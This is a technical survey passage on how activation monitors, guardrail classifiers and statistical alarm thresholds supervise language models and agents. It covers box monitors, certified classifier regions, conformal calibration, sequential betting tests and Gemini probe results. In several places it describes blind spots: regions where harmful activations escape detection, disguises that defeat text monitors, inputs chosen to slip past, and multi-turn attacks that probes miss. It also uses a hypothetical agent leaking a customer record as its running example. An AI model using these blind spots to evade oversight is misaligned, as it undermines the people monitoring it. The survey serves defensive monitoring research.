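Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, record ranges instead of patterns. They group the training activations of each class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster, from the lowest to the highest value of every neuron. In their example, one class produces the activations (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.3), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.3) and (0, 0.39), so its box is [0, 0.04] × [0.27, 0.39]. If the network predicts this class, the monitor accepts (0.03, 0.3) and rejects (0.3, 0.3). It also accepts (0.04, 0.39), a combination that no training image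 produced.

Two guarantees follow. First, the monitor never warns about an input that engineers used to build it. Second, if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, the monitor warns only when the input does not belong to the predicted class. If the input did belong, the prediction would be correct, so convergence would put its activation inside a box and the monitor would not warn.

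No finite sample can confirm convergence. Henzinger and colleagues simulated it by adding the test images to the boxes, which removed the false warnings on those images, as it had to. A rough calculation shows how far a real monitor may be from convergence. If a box records the range of n values of one neuron, a new value from the same distribution is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values. It falls outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1). For d independent neurons, the probability that a new activation lies inside the box is

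(1 − 2/(n + 1))^d.

With 6,000 images and 40 neurons, the chance that an ordinary input triggers no warning is 98.7%. With 10,000 texts and activations of 4,096 numbers, a typical size for a language model with 8 billion parameters, it is 44%. The monitor would therefore warn about more than half of ordinary texts. Real neurons are not independent, which changes the figure but not the trend. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a variant that warns only when several neurons leave their ranges.

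### Small changes that cannot raise an alarm

In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2021) tried these monitors on a laboratory race track. Tiny changes in the lighting pushed activations outside the recorded set and caused false warnings. To prevent this, Cheng recorded the whole range of values that a neuron could take if the training input changed slightly.

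Suppose a monitored neuron computes 2x₁ − x₂. For the training input (0.5, 0.4), its value is 0.6. If each input number may change by up to Δ = 0.1, the neuron's value can range from 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 2 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9. The monitor records this interval instead of the single value 0.6. In a deep network, a program computes such intervals layer by layer. The resulting interval always contains the true range but may be wider than necessary. A monitor of on-off patterns treats a neuron as "either" if its interval includes the switching point.

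Cheng proves that if such a monitor warns, every training input differs from the new input by more than Δ in at least one coordinate. On the track, false warnings fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the monitor detected darkness, ice and a construction site about as often as before. Cheng presents this as a preliminary evaluation. Some other monitors gave no false warnings, but they hardly ever warned about anything.

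The proof guarantees that the monitor raises no warning on inputs near the training data. It does not guarantee that the network handles those inputs correctly, or that the monitor warns about distant ones.

The method is hard to transfer to text because Δ has no natural meaning there. A picture looks the same if every pixel changes by 1%, but tokens cannot change by small amounts. Removing the word "not" from an instruction reverses its meaning. Engineers could apply Δ to the vectors that represent the tokens, but most points near such a vector correspond to no text. *NLP Verification* (2024) calls the mismatch between regions of vector space and the sentences they should represent the "embedding gap".

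### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe ones

Suppose a company builds a box monitor for its office agent from a year of harmless emails. When the agent writes its first email in Welsh, the activations may well leave the box, although the email leaks nothing. If the agent then sends a customer's record to an outside address in the usual format and polite tone, that email breaks R1, but the activations may stay well inside the box because it resembles thousands of permitted emails to colleagues. A monitor that detects unfamiliarity accurately would raise a false alarm about the first email and miss the leak in the second.

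A warning still means that the company's tests have probably not covered this kind of input, which is a reasonable ground for asking a person to look. Robotics engineers often have to rely on such indirect evidence. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan point out that a car's monitor has no independent record of whether a pedestrian is there.

They also describe a way to learn more from the absence of an alarm. Engineers take the box at some layer and prove that no point in it leads the remaining layers to an unsafe output. While the system runs, the monitor checks that each activation stays in the box. If it does, the output is safe, so the proof doesn't have to cover the earlier layers or the enormous space of possible images.

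This argument requires unsafe outputs to be defined numerically, such as a steering angle above some limit. In a language model, the layers above the box produce probabilities for one token, while a leak takes many tokens. The argument fits a classifier better because a classifier outputs a single score.

### Certifying the last layer of a guardrail

Kezins and colleagues, in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verified guardrail classifiers, which are models that score an exchange between a user and an assistant for harm. They enclosed harmful activations in boxes and had to prove that every point in a box raises an alarm. They verified only the last layer, which has the same form as a linear probe, with weights w, bias b, sigmoid σ and threshold τ.

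Because the sigmoid always increases with the score, it is enough to find the lowest score in the box. Each coordinate contributes its own term to the score, so a program can minimise the terms separately. For a box in which coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score is

z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

The smallest value of z in the box, z_min, occurs at the corner where each coordinate with a positive weight is at the lower end of its range and each coordinate with a negative weight is at the upper end. If σ(z_min) > τ, every point in the box raises an alarm. If not, that corner is a counterexample. The calculation is exact and needs one pass through the coordinates.

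For example, let w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and τ = 0.5:

- The box [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] has its lowest score at (0.5, 1). The score is 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, which the sigmoid maps to about 0.38, so the box fails.
- The box [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.4] has its lowest score at (0.5, 0.4). The score is 1 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, which the sigmoid maps to about 0.52, so the last layer provably raises an alarm on the whole box.

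This certificate rules out misses inside the box. In runtime verification terms, it is a limited form of completeness and has no bearing on soundness. A last layer with w = (0, 0) and b = 5 flags everything, so it passes the test on every box.

Kezins and colleagues trained classifiers from three language models, BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified them on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated text about social groups. They built the regions from 10,000 toxic exchanges. To make each box fit the data more tightly, they first rotated the coordinates, then rotated the weights to match, which left every score unchanged. They tried a single box around all the activations and smaller boxes around clusters. They used two thresholds, one that balanced misses against false alarms and a more cautious one equal to the lowest score among 100 toxic test exchanges.

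Every arrangement of boxes failed for all three classifiers at both thresholds. (The paper gives one result for each set of smaller boxes, so some individual boxes may have passed.)

Checking a box gives only a yes or no answer, so they also modelled the harmful activations as Gaussian distributions, or bell curves in many dimensions, and calculated how much of the distribution lies above the threshold. If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score has a normal distribution with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. In the example, a distribution centred on the failed box has its mean at (0.75, 0.5). If its two coordinates are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.25, the example's weights give a score with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.56. The score then has a probability of about 81% of exceeding zero, where the sigmoid gives 0.5.

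| Classifier | AUROC | Toxic test exchanges flagged, balanced threshold | Gaussian certificate, balanced threshold | Gaussian certificate, cautious threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.823 | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.994 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| BERT | 0.956 | 86% | 55% | 100% |

The certificates are exact for the fitted distributions, but they would be exact for toxic text only if its activations followed those distributions. The table gives reasons to doubt that they do. The certificate is above the measured detection rate for GPT-2 and well below it for the other two classifiers, so it is not a reliable bound in either direction. The fit for Llama ignored correlations between coordinates, which there was too little data to estimate. BERT's 100% cannot be exactly true of the toxic exchanges, because one of them scored 0.070, below the cautious threshold of 0.13.

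### How much harm the regions cover

A certificate matters only if new harmful text produces activations inside the region. *NLP Verification* tests this by generating altered versions of the sentences in verified regions and checking how well the regions generalise to them. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic exchanges and checked how many of 100 held-out toxic exchanges fell inside. The single box captured 83% for GPT-2 but only 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. Smaller boxes reduced GPT-2's figure to about 61% and raised Llama's to at most 28%. A Gaussian region captured up to 97% for Llama.

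Kezins and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm widely, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the difference between the models. With n = 9,900, the formula for independent coordinates predicts that a box will capture 86% of new activations in 768 dimensions, as in the standard GPT-2, and 44% in Llama's 4,096. The first prediction is close to the measured 83%. The second is too high, but the rotation makes the box fit its own data unusually closely, which would exclude more new points. A box around harmless text might therefore show a similar drop, and testing this would be a simple way to separate the two explanations.

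The regions came from toxic text, so a certificate would not apply to requests for help with weapons or to leaks of private information.

### Does a counterexample correspond to a real prompt?

Some of the real toxic exchanges inside the single boxes scored as low as 0.070 with BERT, 0.002 with GPT-2 and 0.003 with Llama. These scores are far below either threshold, so any region that encloses all 10,000 exchanges must fail. Running the classifiers on those exchanges would have revealed the same weakness without verification.

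The sets of smaller boxes are less clear, because the clustering method can leave outliers unclustered. A counterexample may be a corner that no text comes near. This is likely in many dimensions, because the worst corner combines the worst value of every coordinate. Suppose 4,096 independent coordinates have equal weights and equal spread, and the data reach four standard deviations in each direction. The score at the worst corner is then 4 × √4096 = 256 standard deviations below the average score. Almost any classifier would fail such a test, so we learn little from a failure alone.

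*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) studies a related question about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. A model with a limited context can receive only finitely many prompts, so prompts can produce only finitely many points in activation space. The paper proves that steered activations almost surely miss all of these points. The theorem does not cover the corners of boxes, but there is no obvious reason for an arbitrary corner to match one of these points.

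However, an attacker does not need to hit the corner exactly. In the failed box [0.5, 1] × [0, 1], the classifier misses every point in the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.75, 1), which is an eighth of the box, so a harmful prompt whose activation lands there escapes detection. The theorem by Mishra and colleagues rules out exact matches but does not bound how close a prompt can come.

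If a counterexample activation comes from a prompt, it almost surely comes from only one, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues. For such activations, Kezins and colleagues overstate the problem when they call it fundamentally impossible to turn a counterexample back into text. The prompt exists but is hard to compute, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes for activations recorded at every position. If no prompt produces a corner, there is no text to recover. Finding out whether a failing region is dangerous requires a search for harmful prompts that land in it, and an unsuccessful search would not prove that none exist.

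### Exact rules over learned concepts

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, divide the monitor differently. Their system has learned detectors for 23 concepts, such as making a threat, discussing taxes or asking the user to click on something. People then write rules that combine the concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Three of the rules are:

- **Tax scam:** threat and taxation.
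- **Phishing:** creating content, and at least one of asking for a click, asking for information, or personal information.
- **Election propaganda:** creating content and electoral politics.

To train a detector, the researchers collect a few hundred short texts that express the concept. They ask the model to think about the concept while revising each text, and record its activations as it writes. This worked better than having the model only read the texts. A small recurrent network, which processes tokens in order, then learns to estimate the probability of each concept. The system keeps a list of the concepts that have passed their thresholds so far, usually over the whole conversation, and evaluates the rules on that list.

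The monitor evaluates each rule exactly. If the list contains *threat* and *taxation*, the tax rule fires, and an operator can see which tokens triggered each concept. The operator can also change a rule without retraining anything. The published rules do not use "not", so when a rule is applied to a whole conversation, nothing later in the conversation can reverse it once it fires.

The form of a rule determines how the detectors' errors combine. If two detectors each recognise their concept in 95% of scams and their errors are independent, a rule that needs both catches about 90% of scams. A rule that accepts any of seven requests to the user accumulates false alarms instead. If each of the seven detectors fires wrongly in 2% of conversations, again independently, at least one does so in about 13%.

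A rule can also fire when it shouldn't, even when every label is right. A user might ask about a tax return and, an hour later, for a threatening line for a villain in a novel. The conversation contains both concepts, so the tax rule fires. The election rule also covers neutral explanations of how to register to vote, as well as propaganda.

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 wrote the conversations, including harmless ones on closely related topics, and GPT-5 checked them. The main results, averaged over the nine kinds, were:

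| Monitor | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 96% | below 1% |
| Classifier trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse | 0.97 | 92% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, which reads text | 0.87 | 93% | 3% |

The comparison with the direct classifier is the most informative because both monitors read activations. It suggests that detecting separate concepts helps distinguish, say, a racist post from a question about an ethnic group's history. The system was trained only on English texts but also caught 86% to 98% of four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. It added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds the model needed for each token.

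The false alarm rate is less certain than the table suggests. It was 0.8% on everyday conversations from one public collection and 8.8% on those from another, and few operators could accept 8.8%. An appendix comparing sources of activations reports rates of 9% for racism and 14% for e-commerce scams with the chosen source, while the main results give 0% for both. Different thresholds might explain this, but the paper gives no explanation.

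GPT-4, given a description of each kind of misuse, did as well as GAVEL on undisguised text. When the researchers hid the harmful content in harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for delusional conversations and 15% for election interference, while GAVEL's stayed above 85% in every category. These disguises targeted monitors that read text, and Rozenfeld and colleagues leave attacks on the concept detectors to future work.

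For R1, a company could check the address in the tool call exactly and use a learned detector only to recognise a customer record. The detector could then cause false alarms only on outgoing mail, but it could still miss a record and let it through.

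## Statistical guarantees on error rates

Engineers who cannot prove that a probe is correct can still prove a limit on how often it raises false alarms. The proof requires calibration data, a set of labelled runs kept out of training, and the assumption that future runs resemble the calibration runs. It doesn't depend on what the activations mean or on how well the probe separates harmful runs from harmless ones.

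### A threshold from 99 runs

The standard method is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use it to turn a classifier's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The same calculation sets an alarm threshold:

1. Collect n harmless runs that played no part in training the probe.
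2. Give each run one score, such as the probe's score for the finished email.
3. Choose the false alarm rate α to allow, and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest score, which is the k/n quantile of the calibration scores. Raise an alarm on any new run that scores higher.

With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the fifth-highest of the 99 calibration scores. A new harmless run exceeds it only if it ranks in the top five of all 100 scores. If the new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, the probability of this is 5%. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, k is larger than n and the method gives no threshold.

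Saying "equally likely" requires assuming exchangeability. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) defines a sequence as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Someone who saw the 100 scores shuffled could therefore only guess which one was new. Independent runs from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but runs from before and after a change of system prompt usually aren't.

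This argument does not depend on the quality of the probe. A probe with random weights would get the same 5% guarantee, but would probably catch only about 5% of the leaks. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the guarantee always holds, but its usefulness depends on the score.

Researchers in runtime verification have used conformal prediction for some years. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues applied it to neural networks that predict whether a physical system under computer control can soon reach an unsafe state. Their monitor rejected predictions with weak conformal support. On 50,000 test states, the networks made an average of 49.4 errors, and the monitor let through an average of 1.4 of them. These are measured results and come with no guarantee.

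### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

The 5% in the example is an average over every calibration set the company might have drawn, but the company has only one. If the runs are independent and no scores tie, the true false alarm rate of the resulting threshold follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The true rate is above 5% for roughly 44% of calibration sets.

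*Time-uniform conformal and PAC prediction* (Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla, 2026) contrasts this with a stronger guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Under PAC, the threshold computed from the calibration set in hand has a true error rate of at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = δ = 0.05, a company with 99 runs has to raise its threshold from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 2%, but the probe catches fewer leaks. The minimum number of runs rises from 19 to the 59 calculated earlier. Gao adds that the runs must be independent for this guarantee, not just exchangeable.

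To bound missed violations instead of false alarms, the company would use violating runs in the same calculation and choose a threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. It would need at least 19 recorded leaks for the average guarantee and 59 for the stronger one. Most companies probably have fewer. Engineers can stage leaks, but the guarantee then covers only leaks like the staged ones.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tests both error rates at once for models that control robots from camera images and instructions. It counts the successful runs with any alarm and the failed runs with no alarm by the time of failure, then compares each count with a binomial distribution. If the probe separates successful and failed runs poorly, there may be no threshold that passes both tests.

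### What goes wrong when a monitor checks every step

The calculation so far uses one score per run, whereas an activation monitor can check every token and stop the agent at the first high score. Suppose each check has a false alarm rate of 1% and a harmless run has 200 independent steps. The probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

so the monitor interrupts about 87% of harmless runs. Without independence, as Gao notes, the per-step rate leaves the per-run rate almost undetermined. Here it could be anything from 1%, if all the false alarms fall in the same runs, to 100%. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figure is probably below 87%, but nobody can work it out from the 1% alone.

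One remedy is to divide the allowed error rate among the steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) uses this method, the Bonferroni correction, as a baseline for agents that make several decisions in a row. If each of K steps has an error rate of at most α/K, the whole run has an error rate of at most α, however the errors depend on each other. A 1% limit over 200 steps allows 0.005% per step, and even the average guarantee then requires 19,999 calibration runs. The operator must also know the number of steps in advance.

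A remedy that needs less calibration data is to take the highest score in each calibration run and apply the quantile formula to those scores. A harmless run triggers an alarm at some step if and only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so 99 runs are enough for a 1% guarantee on whole runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* calibrates its probe this way for its main results. The calibration runs must be as long as the deployed ones, because a run of 2,000 steps has more chances to produce a high score than a run of 200.

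### Betting against a harmless run

The other approach changes what the monitor tracks. Imagine a gambler who bets, step by step, that a run is not harmless. The gambler starts with a wealth of M₀ = 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor that is never negative. The bets have to be fair or worse in a harmless run, meaning that, whatever has happened so far, the next factor has an expected value of at most 1. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then gives

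P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α.

To prove the bound, suppose the gambler stops as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, or at some fixed last step if it never does. Since no bet is favourable, the expected final wealth is at most 1. If the wealth reaches 1/α with probability p, the expected final wealth is also at least p/α. So p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α. The argument works for any last step, so the bound covers runs of any length.

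For α = 0.01, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100. As an example, suppose a probe reports *high* or *low* at each step, independently. In harmless runs it reports *high* 10% of the time and in violating runs 50%. A good factor is the ratio of the two probabilities:

- *High* multiplies the wealth by 0.5/0.1 = 5.
- *Low* multiplies it by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

In a harmless run the expected factor is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.556 = 1, so the bet is fair. Three *high* readings at the start raise the wealth to 5, 25 and then 125, which triggers an alarm. A single *low* reading among them delays the alarm, because 5 × 5 × 0.556 × 5 is about 69. A violating run typically triggers an alarm after roughly ten steps, while at most 1% of harmless runs ever trigger one, even if the monitor checks them for thousands of steps.

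This test works best if a run is bad from the beginning. After ten *low* readings the wealth is below 0.003, and it then takes seven *high* readings in a row to reach 100. An agent that turns harmful halfway through a long task would therefore set off the alarm late.

The threshold of 1/α can also be stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that an operator who commits to a maximum number of steps can use a lower threshold with the same guarantee. If monitoring continues past that maximum, the guarantee may no longer hold.

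The larger difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities of a probe's readings, and if the assumed ones are wrong, the bet may favour the gambler. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing a narrower claim, that a function called a barrier certificate does not increase on average. The function depends on the system's state and should have this property while the system runs safely. Let δ be the latest change in the function and λ ≥ 0 a stake chosen in advance, small enough that 1 + λδ cannot be negative. If the claim is true, 1 + λδ has an expected value of at most 1. The test needs no calibration data. Its alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the system, but Cao and colleagues stress that it does not predict that the system will become unsafe. To use the test on a language model, someone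 would first have to find a function of the activations that does not increase on average while the model runs safely.

### Simple thresholds and sequential tests

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting approach to language model agents. A verifier, usually another language model, scores each step of a run. A small classifier for each step then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the scores so far are in failed runs than in successful ones. Because the ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false alarm rate. *E-valuator* therefore sets the alarm threshold from the highest value the ratio reaches in each of a few hundred held-out runs, which gives a PAC guarantee instead.

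On one set of questions, with false alarms allowed in up to 40% of successful runs, *E-valuator* flagged 78% of the failures and had a false alarm rate of 31%. A variant with a threshold based on Ville's inequality flagged 84%, but its false alarm rate was 41%, just over the limit. The verifier's raw scores, calibrated in the same way, flagged only 36% of the failures. This last comparison somewhat overstates *E-valuator*'s advantage, because the raw scores produced false alarms in only 12% of successful runs, much further below the limit.

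*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, published in July 2026, asks whether the extra machinery is worthwhile. It compares two simple thresholds with two versions of *E-valuator*:

| Monitor | Quantity it checks | Guarantee on false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | Verifier's score | On average over calibration sets |
| Upper confidence bound | Verifier's score | For the calibration set in hand, with probability 1 − δ |
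| *E-valuator*, threshold 1/α | Estimated ratio | Exact only if the ratio is exact |
| *E-valuator*, calibrated threshold | Estimated ratio | For the calibration set in hand, with probability 1 − δ |

Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction from yes-or-no errors to any bounded loss that moves in one direction as the threshold rises. If R̂ is the average loss on n calibration runs and losses lie between 0 and 1, it chooses the most permissive threshold for which

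(n/(n + 1)) R̂ + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 runs and α = 0.05, this allows four false alarms in the calibration set, which gives the same threshold as before.

The tests covered three kinds of text. The first was solutions to mathematics problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26% right. A verifier scored each step. The second was conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies over several turns, and the safety classifier Llama Guard scored each turn. The third was single exchanges, scored by a classifier trained to detect harm token by token.

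False alarms stayed within the allowance except when *E-valuator* used the threshold 1/α, which exceeded allowances of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions. The simple thresholds detected the most harm in single exchanges, and the calibrated *E-valuator* detected the most in longer conversations. On mathematics, the simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, while the *E-valuator* monitors caught more of them but much later. An earlier alarm may well be more useful for a monitor that has to stop a tool call.

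The choice of score mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful exchanges with the specially trained classifier, but fewer than 80% with Llama Guard. When false alarms were allowed on 30% of Mistral's correct solutions, the verifier caught over 90% of the errors, while the model's own token probabilities, which require no extra computation, caught about half. None of these experiments used activation probes, but the methods accept any score.

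The simple thresholds can also bound missed violations, but they then raise more false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that an operator can get such a bound from *E-valuator* by swapping its two hypotheses, although *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes this as impossible. The swapped test starts by assuming that a run will fail and clears it only on strong evidence, which bounds the share of failing runs that it wrongly clears.

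### When no threshold can meet the target

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) studies a different error rate, the rate among the outputs that a system releases. The system withholds any output whose confidence score is below a threshold. Certifying the system means using a calibration set to find a threshold that keeps this error rate below a target α, with 90% confidence.

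Some targets force the system to withhold a lot, however good the score. Let μ be the error rate without any filter, and let the system release a share p of its outputs. The released outputs contribute at most αp to μ, and the rest at most 1 − p, even if every one of them is wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), and the share withheld is

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

A 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate when finding names in news text, so meeting a 10% target for errors among released outputs requires withholding at least 15.6% of all its outputs. For a set of open questions with an average error rate of 80%, the minimum is 78%.

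Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of at most 20%. Depending on the statistical bound, 51, 72 or 80 combinations received a certificate, and all of these met their targets on the test data. Most of the certified combinations were easy cases, in which error varied little. With the best bound, 82% of such combinations were certified, compared with 1.3% of the others.

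This kind of certificate means little when violations are rare. If one run in 1,000 leaks a record, a company with no monitor can truthfully certify that at most 1% of the runs it lets through contain a leak. A bound on the share of leaks that the monitor misses would be more useful.

Kotte also calibrated on one dataset and deployed on another, in 16 tests with a 10% target error rate. Fixed thresholds missed the target in 14 of them, and so did an adaptive method that adjusts its threshold after each released output, at every setting tried. These tests were hard because the error rate without a filter was at least 40% in the new data. A monitor based on Ville's inequality met the target in all 16 by withholding whatever it couldn't certify, and on easier data it released 65% to 97% of outputs. But it needs the correct answer for every input, including those whose outputs it withheld. Kotte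 proves that if labels arrive only for released outputs and the data can change arbitrarily, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target. Operators of safety monitors often have a worse problem, because they review only the runs that raised an alarm and get no labels for the runs they let through.

### When users, prompts or the model change

Deployed language models rarely produce exchangeable runs. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists the reasons: users adapt to earlier replies, the documents a model retrieves change, tool outputs affect later prompts, and developers update the model. Attackers also make runs non-exchangeable by choosing inputs to get past the monitor. According to *Robust Validation* (2020), a change in the inputs alone is enough to break the conformal guarantee.

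After the company updates the model, it needs new labelled runs to recalibrate its activation monitor. Until it has enough of them, it has no threshold with a guaranteed error rate.

Such a change probably explains why Gao's AgentDojo thresholds missed their 10% target. The probe that reached 18.7% on the test set should have had a rate of at most 8.9%, with 95% confidence, based on the calibration data. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, a result this bad would have had a probability of about 0.2%. Both sets used the same model and code but different tasks.

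Li found a more extreme case with models that classify network traffic. In all 12 tests that calibrated on one dataset and then moved to another, the sets of plausible labels never included the true label, even where the model's top answer was right 78% of the time. An operator could notice this failure without knowing any true labels, because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty.

Continuous recalibration can also invalidate the ordinary guarantee, which applies when the operator fixes the size of the calibration set in advance. Scharfstein and Kuchibhotla simulated an analyst who updates a 90% prediction interval after each of 100,000 observations. If the analyst stopped at the worst moment, the interval would cover only 84% of future observations on average. Their method, which chooses more cautious quantiles, kept coverage at the worst moment to 89%.

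Xie recommends running a separate test for changes in the monitor's scores and suspending the old guarantee when the test raises an alarm. The test takes time to detect a change, and until it does, the operator relies on an error rate that no longer applies.

### A population of runs and a single run

Even if nothing changes, a bounded false alarm rate is much weaker than soundness. Suppose one run in 1,000 leaks a record, and a monitor catches 90% of leaks with a false alarm rate of exactly 1%. In 100,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 leaks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless runs. Only about 8% of its alarms are correct, whereas all of a sound monitor's alarms would be.

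The betting test has the same limitation. In the example with *high* and *low* readings, the wealth is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of a leak. If those odds start at 1 to 999, a wealth of 100 raises them to about 1 to 10, which is a probability of about 9%, not 99%.

The bound doesn't have to hold for every type of run. In Gao's experiment, a comparison monitor that read text had an overall false alarm rate of 2.7% at one threshold, but 14.3% on tasks in the messaging program Slack. This difference is compatible with a valid overall guarantee, though the figures come from only two false alarms, both in Slack. An operator can calibrate separately for Slack if there are enough Slack runs. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results showing that the guarantee can't be extended to each individual run without assumptions about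 the distribution.

A company can therefore use a calibrated threshold to decide how many people it needs to review alarms. Those people still have to read each flagged email to see whether it contains a customer record, because they can't determine that from the 1% false alarm rate.

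## How trained probes perform and how they fail without an attacker

Calibration limits a probe's false alarms, but how many violations the probe catches depends on how engineers build it and on what changes afterwards. Even if nobody is trying to evade it, a probe can become less reliable when users paste in longer documents, developers fine-tune the model, or operators move the model to other hardware.

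### Building a probe for deployment

Engineers usually choose which layer to probe by trying several. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on every second layer of a model and kept the layer with the best AUROC on held-out prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead took a layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The probe then has to combine its token scores into one score for the prompt. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request and score 5 each, while the rest score 0. The average is about 0.0006, so a probe that averages will miss the request. A probe that takes the maximum will find it, but every harmless token then adds another chance of a false alarm, as with a monitor that checks every step.

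An attention probe computes a weighted average instead. Let yⱼ be the activation at token j after a small network has transformed it, and let q and v be vectors that the probe learns. The score is

s = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ),

so tokens with a large q·yⱼ count for more. In practice the probe adds up several such averages, each with its own q and v. Kramár and colleagues settled on a rolling version, which applies this formula to every window of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest result.

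Cybersecurity experts collected and labelled short attack requests to train the probes. They also labelled harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Without such examples, a probe could learn to flag any request about security.

The researchers chose the threshold by minimising a weighted error on a separate validation set. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic.

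Many designs add a second, costlier classifier. The probe then has two thresholds. It passes prompts that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model that reads the text. An attack that scores below the lower threshold never reaches the second classifier. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield and colleagues avoid the extra language model by adding terms to the linear probe:

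s = b + w·x + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)² + …

The program computes the next term only while the sigmoid of the score stays close to 0.5. On a public set of harmful and harmless prompts, this was as accurate as the full formula and used only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues compared 13 probes with three Gemini models that read the prompt as text. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and synthetic conversations, and left out long prompts because training on them takes a lot of compute. The long test prompts surrounded a request with whole code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks began innocently and became malicious later.

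| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless conversations flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of a running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.53% |
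| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.04% |

The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks but nearly all of the long ones. Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed the problem but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. The rolling probe did almost as well after training on short prompts alone.

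The probes still performed poorly on multi-turn conversations. The rolling probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included conversations of this kind. The linear probe with a running average missed far fewer, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations, too many for it to be useful.

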